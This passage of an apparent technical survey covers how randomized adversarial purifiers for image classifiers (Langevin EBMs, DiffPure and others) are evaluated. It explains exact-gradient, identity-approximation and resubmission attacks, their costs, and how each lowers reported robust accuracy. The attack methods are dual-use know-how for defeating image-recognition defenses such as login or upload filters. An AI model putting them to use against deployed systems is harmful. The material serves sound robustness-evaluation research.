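The memory needed for the saved images and noise grows with the length of the chain. A CIFAR-10 image takes up about 12 KB, and so does the noise vector for each step. Over 1,500 steps, they take up 37 MB per chain, or about 740 MB for 20 chains. This fits easily in main memory, which is cheaper and usually more plentiful than GPU memory. The 224-by-224 ImageNet purifier from 2022 ran for only 200 steps, and the same scheme would need about 240 MB per chain for it.

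For this purifier, the attacker could halve these figures by not saving the noise, which drops out of each step's derivative. The attacker needs the noise only if they save fewer images, say every tenth one, and have to recreate the rest exactly.

Checkpointing roughly doubles the running time of ordinary backpropagation because the attacker reruns every step during the backward pass. The MEFA evaluation attacked each image with 100 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, which required three million Langevin steps, not counting the recomputation. This took about 13 minutes per image, and a full experiment on 510 images took four and a half days. At that rate, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about three months.

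Du and colleagues ran these experiments on GPUs with only 12 GB of memory each, and checkpointing was already available when Hill and colleagues evaluated their defense. A full-gradient attack on a long chain was therefore possible in 2021, at least on a few hundred images, but with the LeakyReLU energy it would have produced the same gradient as BPDA.

### An energy function with usable curvature

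To get a gradient that differs from the identity approximation, Du and colleagues trained a new EBM with the same structure as the original but a different activation function. They replaced LeakyReLU with SoftLeakyReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftLeakyReLU}(x) = (1-a)\,x + a\sqrt{x^2+e^2} - ae,$$

with $a = 0.49$ and $e = 0.01$. (Here $e$ is a smoothing width, not the base of natural logarithms.) For large positive inputs the slope approaches 1, and for large negative inputs it approaches $1 - 2a = 0.02$. At zero it is 0.51. The slope changes gradually from one value to the other, where LeakyReLU switches abruptly.

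The smoothing is slight. The new function never differs by more than 0.005 from a LeakyReLU with a negative slope of 0.02. Its second derivative is

$$\frac{a\,e^2}{(x^2+e^2)^{3/2}},$$

which is 49 at zero but only 0.05 at an input of 0.1. About 71% of the change in slope happens between −0.01 and 0.01. A unit in the network therefore contributes much curvature only while its input is close to zero. Since each Langevin step also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value, whether a unit falls inside that narrow band at a given step is partly chance. This probably makes the gradient from any one draw noisy and is a good reason to average over 20.

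Changing the activation function without retraining would have been a closer comparison, but it might have damaged the defense, because a small error in the energy gradient can build up over 1,500 steps. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a network with different weights.

### Results on the smooth EBM

Du and colleagues picked 510 CIFAR-10 images at random and used them in all their CIFAR-10 experiments. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 classifier labels 95.10% of them correctly. Putting the smooth purifier in front of the classifier lowers natural accuracy to 84.51%.

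Attacks on this defense used either the identity approximation or exact gradients. Both kinds took 100 PGD steps of 2/255, with 20 draws per step. Success was measured on each attack's final image, using a label averaged over 50 fresh draws. The $\ell_2$ attacks used a budget of 0.5.

| Budget | Gradient | Robust accuracy | Images still labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Identity | 49.80% | 254 of 510 |
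| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Exact | 6.08% | 31 of 510 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Identity | 73.13% | 373 of 510 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Exact | 41.76% | 213 of 510 |

This comparison is the cleanest evidence because both attacks use the same network, images, number of draws and rule for success. Under the 8/255 budget, the attack using the exact gradient succeeded on at least 223 images where the attack using the identity approximation failed.

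The choice of test images adds some sampling error. The 6.08% has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 8.5%. The 49.80% has a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of about 45% to 54%. The 44-point gap between them is roughly 18 times its standard error, and the 31-point $\ell_2$ gap is more than 10 times its standard error, so the choice of images does not explain either gap.

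These intervals do not cover variation between training runs. Du and colleagues report results for one smooth EBM, and another trained from a different random start might be somewhat more or less robust. That variation is probably well below 44 points, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically and uses momentum, also left robust accuracy at 6.08% when run with exact gradients. PGD with a fixed step is therefore probably close to the best this kind of search can do. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, the loss leveled off after about 20 attack steps, which suggests that 100 are enough, although this is only one image. The 6.08% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and several random starts for each image might lower it further.

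The smooth purifier offers little protection against an attacker with an 8/255 budget. PGD reduces an ordinarily trained classifier of this type to 0% accuracy without the purifier, and at most 31 of the 510 images are still classified correctly when it is used. The purifier also causes 54 fewer unmodified images to be classified correctly.

It does better against the $\ell_2$ budget, where it keeps about half of the images that it labels correctly without an attack. But that budget is much smaller, and ADP, the ten-step purifier, kept 73.32% against Lee and Kim's full-gradient attack of the same size. The $\ell_2$ results also cast doubt on the Langevin purifier's 2021 lead over adversarial training at larger $\ell_2$ budgets, because even at a small budget the identity approximation missed attacks that lower the smooth network's accuracy by a further 31 points.

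### From 54.90% to 6.08%

Du and colleagues present their result as a drop in the 2021 defense's robust accuracy, from 54.90% under the original evaluation to 6.08% under MEFA. But the first number is for the original LeakyReLU network and the second is for the smooth one. They also ran BPDA with an adaptive step size on both networks, so the drop can be broken into smaller parts.

| EBM | Gradient | Attack step size | Test images | Final draws | Robust accuracy |
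|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Identity (2021) | Fixed | 10,000 | 150 | 54.90% |
| Original | Identity | Adaptive | 510 | 50 | 53.50% |
| Smooth | Identity | Adaptive | 510 | 50 | 55.10% |
| Smooth | Identity | Fixed | 510 | 50 | 49.80% |
| Smooth | Exact | Fixed | 510 | 50 | 6.08% |

Under the same attack, the original network scores 53.50% and the smooth one 55.10%, a difference well within sampling error. Their natural accuracy is also similar, at 81.12% for the original network in the new evaluation and 84.51% for the smooth one. Switching from an adaptive to a fixed step then lowers the smooth network's score by about 5 points. The remaining 44 points of the fall come from changing the gradient while keeping the network the same.

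The two evaluations also have different rules for success, but this difference would not produce the fall. The 2021 attack had five random starts per image and could succeed at any of its 50 steps. Du and colleagues judged only the last image of each attack, which gives the attacker fewer chances.

So the identity approximation overstated the smooth purifier's robustness by at least 44 points. It probably overstated the original's robustness too. The two EBMs have the same structure and do the same job about equally well, and their activation functions are nearly identical except for the slope on negative inputs. If some harmful perturbations survive the smooth chain, similar ones probably survive the original, which treats photographs in much the same way. LeakyReLU keeps automatic differentiation from recovering the gradient, but it doesn't obviously help the purifier remove perturbations.

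However, the similar scores under BPDA are weaker evidence than they seem. Two purifiers could be equally good at removing the perturbations that BPDA finds but respond differently to perturbations that exploit the chain. The published measurements also don't rule out that smoothing and retraining changed the energy landscape, for instance by making the chain less chaotic and its gradients easier to follow.

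The same uncertainty applies to Hill and colleagues' 2022 mid-run EBM, which Du and colleagues did not attack with exact gradients.

Mitch Hill, first author on the 2021 defense, is also one of three authors on the attack paper. The attack paper's first author, Yuan Du, had worked with him on the mid-run EBMs. Hill's involvement makes it less likely that the attackers misconfigured the defense or had an interest in making it look weak, which are common problems with attack papers. But overlapping teams produced the defense, its original evaluation and the new one, and no independent group has yet repeated the full-gradient attack on a long-run EBM.

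### Testing the original network

An informative attack on the LeakyReLU network would close most of the gap, and the quickest option is a transfer test. Du and colleagues save the final image from every attack, so they could check whether the images that fool the smooth purifier also fool the original one. Checking a saved image with fresh draws took 27 seconds in their evaluation, so all 510 images would take about four hours, compared with four and a half days for a new attack.

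If most of those images also fooled the original defense, that would settle the question, because a successful perturbation counts no matter how the attacker found it. A failure would be much less conclusive, because transfer attacks are often weak. This one is more likely to succeed than most if both defenses use the same classifier and differ only in the EBM.

A stronger test would smooth only the backward pass. The attacker would run the original purifier forward, with its own weights and LeakyReLU, and save the images as before. In the backward pass, they would compute each Hessian as if the network used SoftLeakyReLU, with $a = 0.475$ to match the original negative slope of 0.05. This is a form of BPDA, but it approximates each Langevin step with a slightly smoother version, whereas the identity approximation ignores the step. It would take about as much compute as MEFA.

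The attacker would have to choose the smoothing width $e$. If it is too small, few units have inputs close enough to zero to contribute curvature, and the gradient is very noisy. If it is too large, the smoothed network no longer resembles the real one. The attacker could probably find a good width by trying several on a few dozen images.

The attacker can also estimate the curvature without changing the activation function at all, by comparing energy gradients at two nearby images:

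$$\nabla^2 U(x_k)\,g \approx \frac{\nabla U(x_k + hg) - \nabla U(x_k - hg)}{2h}.$$

For a piecewise linear energy, this difference is zero if both images lie on the same facet. But with a larger $h$, the line between them crosses many creases, and the difference reflects the overall bend of the surface. Computing it takes two ordinary energy gradients per step and no second derivatives. As with the smoothing width, the attacker would have to find a suitable $h$ by experiment.

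Du and colleagues don't report a transfer test or an attack that smooths the backward pass. Yuan Du's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification* (Du, 2025), covers both the mid-run EBMs and MEFA, but its abstract doesn't mention either experiment. Until someone runs one, the lowest published robust accuracy for the original network under an attack that includes the purifier is 53.50%.

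## Deciding whether a random classifier has been broken

On the images from the exact-gradient attack, the smooth purifier's robust accuracy is 6.08% when each verdict averages 50 draws and 8.43% when it uses one. On the images from the identity attack, averaging raises accuracy instead, from 44.14% with one draw to 49.80% with 50. Each pair of results uses the same purifier and images, and differs only in the rule for deciding whether an attack has succeeded.

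### Four possible rules

A tester can count an attack as successful if the label is wrong on a single draw, after averaging the logits over $H$ draws, on a majority of $H$ draws, or on at least one of $N$ resubmissions of the same image. The table shows how often each of three images would count as broken, assuming that draws are independent and that each is either right or wrong.

| Rule | Image right in 98% of draws | Image right in 60% of draws | Image right in 40% of draws |
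|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong draw | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong majority of 51 draws | Almost never | 7% | 93% |
| At least one wrong draw in 10 resubmissions | 18% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Averaging the logits usually gives much the same verdict as a vote, but a few very confident draws can outweigh many hesitant ones.

A single draw is the right test for a system that purifies each image once and acts on the result, such as a camera that has no time for more. Averages and majorities suit a system that can run many draws per image and gives the attacker only one chance, such as an offline scan of a photo collection. Resubmission is the right test for a login page or an upload filter, where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and one success is enough.

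### The case for the average and the case for resubmission

Hill and colleagues argued that a fair evaluation has to target the expected classifier $F$. Earlier attackers and defenders had judged random defenses on one draw, or on the 10 to 30 draws used to build the attack gradient. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label varied between batches of about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. On this view, a wrong label from an unlucky batch is noise that the defender could have removed by averaging more draws.

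Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make the opposing case in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same image. This attacker needs no gradients and sees only the final label. If the defense labels the image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets all $N$ submissions right with probability $p^N$. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

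Voting reduces the problem without removing it. An image that is classified correctly in 60% of draws is misclassified by a 51-draw majority vote only 7% of the time, but an attacker who can force ten separate votes will win at least one about half the time. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. Even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies, accuracy fell below that of a fixed-noise version as the number of attempts grew. A fixed-noise defense also makes mistakes, but sending the same image again never changes its answer.

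The disagreement is largely about who controls the number of attempts. $F$ is the better target for comparing attacks because it isolates the perturbation's effect on the purifier's usual answer. But someone deciding whether to protect a login page with a random purifier needs the resubmission figure, which can be poor even when the accuracy of $F$ is high.

### False breaks during a long attack

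Suppose the purifier mislabels an image in 2% of draws and the attack has no effect at all. A tester who checks one draw at each of 50 attack steps, and stops at the first wrong label, will declare the image broken with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

With five random starts per image, the probability is over 99%.

Hill and colleagues' attack guards against this by screening each step with 15 draws and confirming apparent breaks with 150. Screening 50 steps takes 750 draws, whereas using 150 draws at every step would take 7,500.

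The screening test would not be enough alone. If averaging the draws works like a majority vote, an image that is misclassified in 30% of draws fails a 15-draw test 5% of the time, so it has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 steps. It has less than a one-in-a-million chance of also failing a 150-draw test.

Even with the confirmation, borderline images can be wrongly counted as broken. $F$ correctly labels an image that is misclassified in 45% of draws, but the image fails the 15-draw screen about 35% of the time and the confirmation about 10% of the time. It therefore has about a 3% chance of failing both at any given step, and roughly an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. Repeated testing makes a defense look weaker than it is, so it can't explain why 54.90% was too high for the 2021 defense. It probably had little effect on that figure, since Du and colleagues'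 retest, which judged only one image per attack, gave nearly the same result.

### Why more draws can raise or lower robust accuracy

A majority vote moves accuracy away from 50%, up if a single draw is usually right and down if it is usually wrong. With 15, 51 and 151 draws, a per-draw accuracy of 60% rises to 79%, 93% and over 99%, while one of 40% falls to 21%, 7% and under 1%.

After a weak attack, the purifier still labels many images correctly in most draws, and extra draws correct the occasional error. After a strong attack, it gets most images wrong in most draws, and extra draws remove the occasional lucky success. Du and colleagues give this explanation for the effect of extra draws, and it fits their results on the smooth EBM.

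Whether more draws raise or lower accuracy depends on how per-draw accuracy varies across images, as well as on its average. Under the identity attack the average was 44.14%, below one half, yet using 50 draws raised accuracy. Two invented splits give results close to the measured figures. For the identity attack, if half the images are classified correctly in 80% of draws and the other half in 8%, one draw per image gives an accuracy of 44% and a large vote gives 50%. For the exact-gradient attack, if 6% of images are classified correctly in 90% of draws and the rest in 3%, one draw gives about 8% and a large vote gives 6%.

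| Attack on the smooth EBM | Robust accuracy, 1 draw | Robust accuracy, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, $\ell_\infty$ | 44.14% | 49.80% |
| Exact gradient, $\ell_\infty$ | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| Identity, $\ell_2$ | 63.33% | 73.13% |
| Exact gradient, $\ell_2$ | 41.96% | 41.76% |

In the last row, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Diffusion purifiers show the same pattern. For DiffPure under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 50 draws raised accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08% with the identity attack and lowered it from 43.53% to 41.76% with exact gradients.

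The apparent advantage of exact gradients therefore depends on the rule. On the smooth EBM under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two attacks differ by 36 points with one draw and by 44 points with 50 draws.

### Judging saved images

Du and colleagues judge their saved images in a separate validation program, so a tester can change the rule without rerunning the attack.

To see how much the verdict depends on chance, they ran three trials on the same 60 images with DiffPure as the defense.

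| Draws per image | Robust accuracy in the three trials | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 1.67 points |

The trend is as expected, though three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation well. With 50 draws, the highest and lowest results differ by only two images. The choice of images matters more. On the full set of 510, DiffPure's robust accuracy under this type of attack was 41.76%, about 15 points below the average for these 60 images.

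The tester also has to choose which image from each attack to judge: the first one the defense mislabeled, the last one the attack produced, or the one with the highest loss. The first mislabeled image is a poor choice because it is selected partly by chance. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, its loss was much lower than the loss the attack reached later. Accepting the original wrong label makes the attack look too strong. If the tester instead stops the attack there and checks the image again with fresh draws, the attack may look too weak, because a longer attack might have found a better perturbation.

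Du and colleagues evaluated the last image from PGD and the highest-loss image from APGD. When loss estimates are noisy, an image can have the highest estimated loss by chance, but the two choices gave similar results on DiffPure (41.76% and 42.75%) and identical results on the smooth EBM.

### Re-checking DiffAttack

Du and colleagues also applied their validation program to *DiffAttack* (2023), a rival attack by Kang, Song and Li. *DiffAttack* adds a second term to the attacker's loss that pushes a diffusion purifier's intermediate images off course, and it processes the purifier's run in segments to save memory. Its published robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is 46.88%, but the re-check gave 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% with 50. For another diffusion purifier, the published figure was 54.69%, and the re-check gave 67.65% with 50 draws.

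About six points of the 15-point difference on DiffPure appeared when the re-check went from one draw to 50. The other nine were already there with a single draw, so they must have another cause, possibly counting the first mislabeled image as a success. The tests may also have differed in other ways, since the published natural accuracies for the two purifiers were 87.50% and 100%, while the re-check found 93.33% and 89.80%.

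The team that ran the re-check was promoting a competing attack, which left DiffPure at 42.75% under the same validation. The team had an interest in DiffAttack looking weak, and a mistake in running someone else's code could also have made it look weak. Another team's result gives the re-check some support. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues ran an attack with DiffAttack's extra loss term against DiffPure and measured an average robust accuracy of 57.60% over ten single-draw tests per image. This is close to the one-draw re-check result, although the classifier was larger. But *DiffHammer* also proposes a rival attack, and nobody without a rival attack has published a re-check.

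### Counting resubmissions

Wang and colleagues test each attacked image ten times and report two figures. Average robust accuracy is the share of all tests that the defense gets right. Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of images that it gets right all ten times. They give two examples where the second figure matters, a login page and a face-recognition lock that allows five attempts.

They also show that the number of tests $N$ should be at least the number of attempts $M$ that the attacker will have. An image that is right in 80% of draws passes a single test four times out of five, but survives five attempts only 33% of the time. With enough tests, and $n$ of them wrong, an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ attempts is

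$$\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

If a classifier makes one error in ten tests, the estimated probability of no errors in five attempts is 50%. No unbiased estimate exists when the number of tests, $N$, is smaller than the number of attempts, $M$.

The DiffHammer attack is designed for defenses whose random runs have different weaknesses. Some runs of a purifier might turn an attacked image of a cat into one breed of dog and some into another, so the average gradient may not lead efficiently to either. At each step, DiffHammer estimates which runs a single perturbation could fool together and gives their gradients more weight. It then backpropagates the weighted sum through one representative run. On DiffPure, this left average robust accuracy only about 3.5 points higher than backpropagating through all ten runs, which took about ten times as long. Replacing the purifier's derivative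 with the identity raised it by 27 points.

This approach suits an attacker who can resubmit. A perturbation that fools 40% of draws usually fails against a vote over many draws, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten single-draw attempts.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) adopted the same attack and both figures. Its purifier uses a network that learns to move attacked images back toward clean ones. A deterministic version trains on images attacked with PGD. A random version adds Gaussian noise to the image and learns to remove it, without training on attacked images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with the 8/255 budget.

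| Purifier | Tested by | Natural accuracy, average / all ten right | Robust accuracy, average / all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Wang and colleagues | 90.98% / 76.56% | 42.54% / 22.66% |
| DiffPure | Collaert and colleagues | 89.99% / 73.69% | 40.64% / 17.70% |
| FlowPure, random | Collaert and colleagues | 89.60% / 74.59% | 43.12% / 21.87% |
| FlowPure, deterministic | Collaert and colleagues | 96.00% / 96.00% | 1.17% / 1.17% |

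Accuracy on unmodified images shows how many of the errors come from resubmission alone. In Collaert and colleagues' test, DiffPure mislabeled about a quarter of unmodified photographs at least once in ten tries, while the classifier without it mislabeled only 4%. A low worst-case accuracy is therefore a real problem for a login page, but poor evidence that an attacker has found a powerful perturbation.

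*DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, also criticizes testing only one random purification and finds that the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapses once the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

Nobody has published a resubmission figure for the Langevin purifier. It would probably be worse than DiffPure's, since the smooth version's natural accuracy with one draw is only 75.88%. Du and colleagues' 50 validation draws per image would be enough to estimate the resubmission figure if they kept the label from each draw.

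### Taking the randomness out

A defender can make resubmitting the same image useless by using the same noise every time. Lucas and colleagues tried this on two purifiers and concluded that most of the protection did not come from randomness. For the EBM defense by Grathwohl and colleagues, the random and fixed versions were almost equally robust. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with three.

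These tests provide little evidence of how robust the fixed versions are. Later attacks with better gradients reduced the random version of DiffPure to around 42% accuracy, so the attack that left it at 88% missed most of the successful perturbations. A stronger attack might also reveal a larger difference between random and fixed noise.

Fixing the noise makes a defense easier to examine. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force check that picks between one and six random directions around an image and tries a grid of points along them. If the grid finds wrong labels where PGD finds none, the gradients are probably misleading. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that earlier attackers had broken, the grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single PGD run found 63%. For the 2021 Langevin purifier with its noise fixed, testing 1,001 points along one direction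 would take about two minutes per image. Their six-dimensional grid has up to 531,441 points and would take about 19 hours.

An attacker can still submit a slightly altered copy of the image. If the chain is as chaotic as Hill and colleagues believed, changing a few pixels by one brightness level might work almost as well as drawing new noise.

In February 2026, Hoang and colleagues proposed PurSAMERE, a purifier that uses fixed noise. It adds noise to an image, measures how badly a score network reconstructs it, and searches for a nearby image with a lower reconstruction error. The search favors images whose error stays low when they are shifted slightly, since an isolated low point may just be a flaw in the network. It takes 232 steps, with four noise samples at each. The classifier also trains on purified images. Hoang and colleagues argue that fixing the noise makes test results more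 reliable and averaging over draws unnecessary.

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, PurSAMERE's reported natural accuracy is 85.68%, and its robust accuracy is 69.08% against a 20-step attack that knows the noise. A 200-step attack on 1,000 images reduced accuracy to 67.9%. Both attacks used the identity approximation. The paper compares the 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure, a figure taken from other researchers and attributed to the same kind of attack with averaging. That attribution is doubtful, because Du and colleagues measured 86.08% for DiffPure under an identity attack. The 42.2% is much closer to what exact gradients produce, so PurSAMERE may have been tested against a weaker attack than DiffPure was.

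Fixing the noise does not correct the error from the identity gradient, which overstated the smooth Langevin purifier's robust accuracy by 44 points. It also overstated the robustness of deterministic FlowPure, whose accuracy was 92.23% when the attacker ignored the purifier, 13.34% under an identity attack and 1.17% under DiffHammer. Hoang and colleagues used the identity because their purifier clips values and runs an iterative search, which they say makes it hard to differentiate. Checkpointing can handle a search of 232 steps, and clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere, so an exact-gradient attack looks feasible as long as the score network has informative second derivatives. Until someone runs one, 67.9% is only a loose upper bound on their purifier's robust accuracy.

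## What the results changed in evaluating randomized purifiers

Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy network before exact gradients could help them, which leaves a gap in the evidence on Langevin purifiers. Purifiers built on diffusion models avoid this problem because, as with ADP, the attacker needs only the network's first derivatives. A tester can therefore run both identity and exact-gradient attacks on the same published network.

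### Falling estimates for DiffPure

Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It adds enough Gaussian noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation, then removes the noise over about 100 steps on CIFAR-10, adding a little fresh noise at each step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Backpropagating through all the steps took too much memory, so Nie and colleagues estimated the gradient with the adjoint method. Under their attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with the 8/255 perturbation budget.

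The adjoint method treats purification as a continuous process that follows a differential equation. A numerical solver starts from the purified image and the gradient there, then works back toward the input, reconstructing the intermediate images and updating the gradient at each step. This needs little memory and is exact in theory, but the solver takes finite steps, so the reconstructed images can drift from the ones the purifier produced. Lee and Kim instead proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Backpropagating through it gives the attacker an exact gradient for a slightly different purifier.

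Later papers, including *ADBM* (2024) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also used checkpointing to get exact gradients.

| Tested by | Gradient | Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.84% |
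| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD with EOT | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.93% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 41.76% |

Changing the gradient from adjoint to surrogate lowered Lee and Kim's accuracy estimate by about 28 percentage points. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60% even with the surrogate gradient. Liu and colleagues found that a bug in AutoAttack's mode for random defenses made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they were. After they fixed it, AutoAttack and PGD gave similar results.

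Liu and colleagues' two results show that an exact gradient isn't enough if the attack is too small. The longer exact-gradient attacks put DiffPure somewhere in the 40s, and the remaining differences could come from the choice of images, the sampler and the rule for counting an attack as successful. Several teams contributed to this estimate, but the exact-gradient result for the Langevin purifier comes from one team.

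When Du and colleagues reran the adjoint attack on a small sample, it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. That is much weaker than the original attack, so their rerun may not have matched the original settings. It was also slower than the exact method, at 23 minutes per image compared with 18. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes and left accuracy at 50.59%, roughly 9 points above the exact-gradient result.

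Adjoint gradients can make a harmful defense look useful. SODEF, a 2021 defense, adds a layer based on a differential equation to a classifier that already has a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF's robust accuracy was 57.76%, an apparent improvement. Lee and Kim backpropagated through the layer directly and got 49.28%, so the layer had made the classifier easier to attack.

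### No fixed correction for the identity approximation

Du and colleagues tested DiffPure and a second diffusion purifier (labeled DDPM below) with the same identity and exact-gradient attacks they used on the smooth EBM.

| Purifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, identity | Robust accuracy, exact | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 44 points |
| DDPM | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 41 points |
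| Smooth EBM | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 44 points |

Switching from the identity attack to exact gradients lowered accuracy by similar amounts for the diffusion purifiers and the smooth EBM, but it left the EBM with much less. The diffusion purifiers lost about half of the accuracy they had kept under the identity attack, and the smooth EBM lost 88%.

The drops vary too much for 41 to 44 points to serve as a standard correction for older scores, so a purifier tested only with an identity attack needs a new test. With the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the same three purifiers' scores fell by 12, 17 and 31 points. In Lee and Kim's tests, the score of a guided diffusion purifier called GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when they replaced the identity with the surrogate gradient. The score of DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero under a direct-gradient attack.

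*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes identity attacks' weakness against diffusion purifiers to how much these purifiers change an image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured these changes on CIFAR-10. Purification increased the average $\ell_2$ distance between attacked images and the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64.

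How the purified image responds to changes in the input matters more for the identity gradient, and Liu and Wei also measured this. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly altered images to about a quarter of its original radius. It mostly removed changes that led away from realistic images and largely preserved changes between realistic ones. An identity attack can't distinguish the two kinds of change, as in the two-pixel example.

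### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

DiffPure and similar purifiers keep around 40% accuracy even against attacks that use exact gradients. This may be because they remove some of the perturbations, because their randomness protects them, or because the attacks are still too weak.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness by giving the attacker some or all of the noise that the purifier would use. They tested a DDPM version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

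| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Either source of noise alone preserved much of the defense's effectiveness. In a similar test by Liu and Wei, accuracy fell from 59.3% under an attack with EOT to 23.7% when the attacker knew all the noise.

Both teams concluded that most of the measured robustness came from randomness, but they interpreted this differently. Liu and colleagues think randomness can provide real protection. In one test, they gave the attacker 128 noise sequences and averaged the attack direction over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known sequence. This suggests that no perturbation works well against every sequence, although the test used a one-step attack, which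 might have missed such a perturbation.

Liu and Wei call the protection gradient masking, meaning it hides successful perturbations from the attacker without removing them. They argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it targets the average over many draws while the deployed purifier runs only once. As evidence, they report a correlation of only 0.17 between the EOT perturbation and the one PGD finds when given the noise. Perturbations for two different known noise sequences had a correlation of 0.08.

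These correlations could be low even if averaging worked. Suppose the best perturbations for different noise sequences all have correlation $\rho$ with each other. The average of infinitely many of them then has correlation $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each one, which is about 0.28 when $\rho = 0.08$. In this simple model, even a perfect average differs greatly from the best perturbation for any single draw. The measured 0.17 suggests that more draws would help somewhat, but most of the mismatch comes from draws having different weak points.

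The 16.80% and 23.7% figures help measure how much the purifier relies on keeping its noise secret. They aren't better estimates of its ordinary robust accuracy, because the defender may normally keep the noise secret.

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows the noise, and Liu and Wei found that it rises as the purifier shrinks changes more strongly. At a low noise setting, the purifier shrank random changes to 55% of their original size and had 0.1% robust accuracy. The figures were 23% and 23.7% at the usual setting, and 20% and 35.3% at a still higher one.

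The smooth Langevin purifier adds fresh noise 1,500 times per draw, yet EOT with exact gradients reduces its accuracy to 6.08%. A large amount of randomness therefore doesn't guarantee protection. Randomness helps only if different noise sequences are vulnerable to different perturbations, and on this purifier the attack usually found one perturbation that worked against most draws.

### The dispute over gradients and retries

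*DiffBreak* criticizes single-draw tests and also attributes DiffPure's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients. Its February 2026 version lists errors in earlier attack code that was supposed to compute exact gradients. Rounding in a common solver library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some programs also processed draws one at a time, so averaging over enough of them was slow.

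A full-gradient attack with corrected code reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.19% when one wrong label in ten draws counted as a break. Wang and colleagues had reported 36.91% for a comparable attack. Better gradients explain part of the difference. But the attack tests ten draws at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first wrong label, so some of the breaks are probably due to chance.

Accuracy under the identity attack depended heavily on the evaluation rule. It was 32.81% under the one-error rule but 72.27% when the defense took a majority vote over the ten draws. The full-gradient attack left 39.45% accuracy under the majority rule. Accuracy under the two attacks therefore differed by 33 points with the majority rule, compared with 16 points with the one-error rule.

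The 39.45% accuracy is close to Du and colleagues' 41.76%, although the two teams used different code, classifiers and attacks. This agreement is good evidence that a DiffPure system that combines many draws keeps roughly 40% accuracy against current attacks with the 8/255 budget.

*DiffBreak* also includes a theorem about why purification fails. An attacker who differentiates through the purifier steers the whole denoising process toward images that the classifier mislabels, so the purifier no longer reliably produces natural, correctly labeled images. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes, but it doesn't predict how many images an attacker can get mislabeled with a change of at most 8/255.

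A second attack in *DiffBreak* makes smooth changes that spread across neighboring pixels and limits them with a measure of perceived similarity instead of the 8/255 bound. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws. Protection against small independent changes to pixels evidently doesn't extend to smoother ones. Because this attack allows different changes, the 2.73% doesn't replace the estimate of about 40%.

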